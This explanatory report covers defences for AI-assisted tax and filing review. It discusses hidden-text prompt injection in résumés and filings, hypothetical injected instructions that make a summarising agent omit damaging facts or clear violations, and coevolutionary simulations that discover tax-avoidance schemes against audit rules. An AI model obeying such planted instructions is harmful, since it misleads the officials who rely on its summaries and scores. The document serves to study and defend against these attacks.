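The 2026 résumé study by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues is a newer test of a similar method. It looked for hidden text before judging the text's purpose, so it also caught hidden lists of skills. PhantomLint would probably miss most of these lists because they don't resemble the suspicious phrases it looks for. The study's manual checks imply that its method wrongly flagged about 280 of 196,682 résumés, or 0.14 percent, which is close to Murray's false-positive rate even though the documents were different.

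### What other protections stop

If the text added in the peer-review experiment was visible on the page, neither tool would have caught it, because it looked like an ordinary notice. An agency needs several protections because none of them covers everything.

| Protection | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the page with the extracted text | Text hidden from people | Visible instructions and false claims |
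| Converting documents to a standard form | Hidden layers, comments and invisible characters | Anything in the visible text |
| Separating instructions from submitted material | Some injected instructions | Instructions that the model follows anyway, and persuasive wording |
| Using structured fields | Text that doesn't belong in any field | False values and misleading free text |
| Combining different models | Alterations that fool only one model | Alterations that fool all of them |
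| Limiting what the model can decide | Serious harm from a single bad output | Summaries that mislead the person who decides |

None of these protections would expose David's claim of $14,900, which only third-party data or an audit could show to be false.

Converting documents to a standard form removes hidden text even if no detector flags it. The cleaning step in Bicakci's design for grant applications does this and also removes comments and revision history.

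Cleaning can also remove information that counts against the filer. An investment adviser might disclose a conflict of interest in a chart that the software drops, so a person reading the page would see the disclosure but the model wouldn't. PhantomLint looks only for words that are in the file but not on the page, so an agency should also check for content that is on the page but missing from what the model receives.

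Marking which text comes from the agency and which from the filer takes little effort, but it isn't reliable. For example, the quotation marks around the Estonian essays did not protect the model that graded them. An agency can measure how much a stronger separation helps by running the same altered filings through the system with and without it.

Structured fields block injected instructions more reliably. A model could extract the date, amount and supplier from each invoice, and a separate formula could score only those three values. An instruction in the invoice would not reach the formula. It could still make the model extract a wrong amount, but software or staff can check that amount against the invoice. The agency loses whatever doesn't fit into the fields, such as an evasive explanation. Adding a free-text field would keep such explanations but could also let injected instructions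 through.

Combining models helps only if they fail on different filings. Suppose one model clears 200 of the 400 altered violations and another clears 160. If their errors are unrelated, both will clear about 80 of the same violations. If the same alterations work on both, they may share all 160, and the first model will catch nothing that the second missed. Two models from different companies may still have been trained on much of the same text, so the agency has to measure how often they miss the same violations.

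The rule for combining the results matters as much as the choice of models. If a flag from either model is enough, the system catches 320 of the 400 violations when the models' errors are unrelated, but the false-alarm rate rises from 10 percent for each model to 19 percent for the system. If both models have to agree, the false-alarm rate falls to 1 percent, but the system catches only 120 violations, because a filer needs to fool just one model. FedScoop reports that the IRS has a tool that assesses the output of several models to flag possible fraud for a person to review, but doesn't specify how the tool combines those outputs.

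Finally, an agency can limit what the model can do with its conclusions. FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* describes a pilot in which an AI agent would read a taxpayer's reply, summarise it and build a case file for an employee to decide. The official in charge says people will always make the judgments. Requiring a human decision prevents an injected instruction from closing a case directly, but the instruction could still make the agent omit the most damaging fact from the summary. The employee should therefore have the original reply and a list of passages the agent left out.

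A stronger restriction would let the language model raise a filing's priority but never lower it. A filer then couldn't use an injected instruction to cancel a high score from another model. The restriction is less effective when the agency can audit only a fixed number of filings, because raising some filings pushes others down the list. It also doesn't stop someone from planting text in a competitor's documents to get the competitor audited.

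### Letting schemes and audit rules evolve

Human testers can try only a limited number of schemes. Hemberg and colleagues built a simulation called STEALTH that searches for tax schemes and audit rules at the same time. It represents taxpayers and partnerships as a network in which they own shares of one another and exchange assets. For each transaction, STEALTH checks whether the law allows it, transfers the assets, and calculates the tax.

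The simulation focuses on schemes that exploit an asset's basis, which is usually what the owner paid for it. If someone buys a partnership share for $40,000 and sells it for $80,000, the taxable gain is $40,000. A scheme that artificially raises the basis makes the gain look smaller or makes it look like a loss. Each transaction can look lawful on its own, so an auditor can detect the abuse only by looking at the whole sequence.

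An audit score sheet gives each sequence a score, *s*, that represents the likelihood of an audit. If the scheme produces a deductible loss of *L*, the two sides receive

scheme: *L*(1 − *s*)

score sheet: −*L*(1 − *s*)

The program keeps the schemes and score sheets that do best, then changes and recombines them to produce the next generation. For example, a scheme with a loss of $100,000 and an audit score of 0.2 is worth $80,000. If the score sheets adapt and raise its score to 0.9, it is worth only $10,000. A different scheme with a loss of $60,000 and a score of 0.1 is now worth $54,000, so it spreads instead. (These amounts are invented.)

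Hemberg and colleagues report that the two sides moved in cycles. In the example, if the score sheets change to catch the second scheme but no longer catch the first, the first becomes profitable again. An agency that replaces its old checks whenever it finds a new scheme may create the same opportunity.

The simulation needs no taxpayer data, so it can search for schemes that no auditor has recorded, but without that data it can't show how common a scheme is. The formula includes no penalty for the evader and no cost for suspecting honest taxpayers. An agency would have to test an evolved score sheet on lawful transactions before using it, as it would any other repair.

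*Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Bhattacharya, 2025) uses language models for the two roles. One acts as a tax planner that tries to reduce both tax and suspicion, and the other as an auditor that writes patterns for detecting avoidance. The planner repeatedly found a known scheme and also found variants that worked better than the known versions. The auditor's patterns became more specific in response, and the two again moved in cycles.

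The new variants worked in a simulation but might not survive a real audit. Still, the same method could help a promoter of tax shelters as much as an agency. An agency that runs such a simulation should protect the results as carefully as its scoring formula, at least until it has tested and deployed a check for the variants.

### Watching the system after deployment

Test results can become outdated as tax law changes, filers adapt, and vendors update their models. The agency should repeat its paired test after every significant change, with some new filings each time so that developers can't tailor the model to the old ones. A vendor's update could undo a repair even if the agency changes nothing. The AI policy that the IRS (2026) issued in February directs project teams to require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features or components to a system.

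Some warning signs appear during everyday operation, such as a sudden increase in hidden text or in disagreements between models. The share of filings the model flags is less informative. In the earlier example, 500 filers learned to game the model, and flags fell from 13,500 to 13,000, or from 13.5 to 13 percent of filings. With about 8,300 filings a month, chance alone could move the monthly share by 0.7 points in either direction, so the agency could easily overlook a fall of 0.5 points.

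The fall in flags would be clearer over a whole year, but the agency still wouldn't know its cause. Flags would fall for a good reason if many plumbers followed Anna's example and kept better records. The agency would need random audits to find out whether that was the cause.

General computer-security monitoring doesn't fill this gap. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Rates IRS Cybersecurity Not Effective for FY 2026* reports that the IRS received the highest possible rating for handling security incidents, partly because it can isolate threats and misdirect attackers. Its threat detection was rated below effective because it had not updated its monitoring strategy after a reorganisation. Even excellent network monitoring might treat a manipulated tax return as routine, because the return arrives through the normal filing system.

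### When an attack gets through

If an examiner finds a hidden instruction in the letter David sent to explain his vehicle costs, the agency should first preserve the evidence needed to reconstruct what happened: the original file, the extracted text, the model's complete input and output, and the model version.

Staff can then run the letter several times with the instruction and several times without it. If the results differ consistently, the instruction probably affected the review. If they don't, the attempt may have failed, but the agency still has to find out who added the instruction. David might have used a template from his tax preparer, in which case other clients' letters may contain the same text.

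While staff search for related filings, the agency should stop the model from clearing similar letters. In the meantime it needs a fallback, such as an older model, random selection or manual review. An agency that has dismissed the people who used to do the reviews may feel pressure to keep a compromised model running. After fixing the weakness, the agency should reconsider the filings that the model cleared while it was vulnerable, and add the attack to its tests.

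The IRS policy covers part of this process. If a high-impact AI tool isn't performing well enough, officials must plan to discontinue it until it meets the requirements. If they can't reduce the risk properly, the agency must suspend access, halt operations, secure the data and begin repairs. These provisions include nothing about reopening filings that the tool has already cleared.

### What government guidance requires

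In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for high-impact AI in federal agencies. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies had until April 2026 to adopt them and must safely stop using AI that doesn't comply.

The IRS policy applies the memorandum to taxes. It presumes that AI is high-impact if it influences whether the IRS audits a taxpayer or which parts of a return the audit covers. The IRS must test such tools before deployment, keep monitoring them afterward, assess their impact, train staff, provide human oversight and offer a means of appeal. It must also consult users and the public. An internal team reviews these practices before an official accepts the risk.

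The policy lets the Treasury's chief AI officer waive a requirement and lets the IRS certify a pilot to proceed without one. An official can also decide, subject to internal review, that a presumed high-impact tool isn't high-impact after all. A tool is high-impact only if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect, so an official might argue that a selection score is only advice, even though a low score can settle a case by itself.

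The policy's general principles call for AI to withstand "adversarial manipulation", but its minimum practices require only that teams test before deployment, without specifying adversarial testing. A team could therefore meet that requirement by testing accuracy on past returns, which no one had altered to deceive the new model.

In September 2026 TIGTA reported on five deployed high-impact tools that help the IRS select its work. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments that predated the OMB memorandum. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that only one of the five had any documents describing its testing. Staff told TIGTA that they had checked the data for all five, so the missing records don't establish that no tests were run.

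The missing records concerned data quality. Neither FedScoop's nor ExecutiveGov's account of the report mentions adversarial testing, so it is unclear whether the IRS tests these tools that way. A data-quality check could confirm that the model received the vehicle costs David reported, but it wouldn't reveal that he chose the figure to get past the model.

Nobody can repeat an adversarial test after an update unless the team recorded which filings it used, what it changed and which version of the model it tested. ExecutiveGov reports that the tools draw on a data warehouse whose web page advises against using it in place of the original systems for operational decisions.

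The IRS agreed with TIGTA's recommendations. It introduced standard procedures for checking data quality in July 2026 and promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact tools by November. As of July, its research and analytics office said it had not received Treasury guidance on implementing the OMB memorandum.
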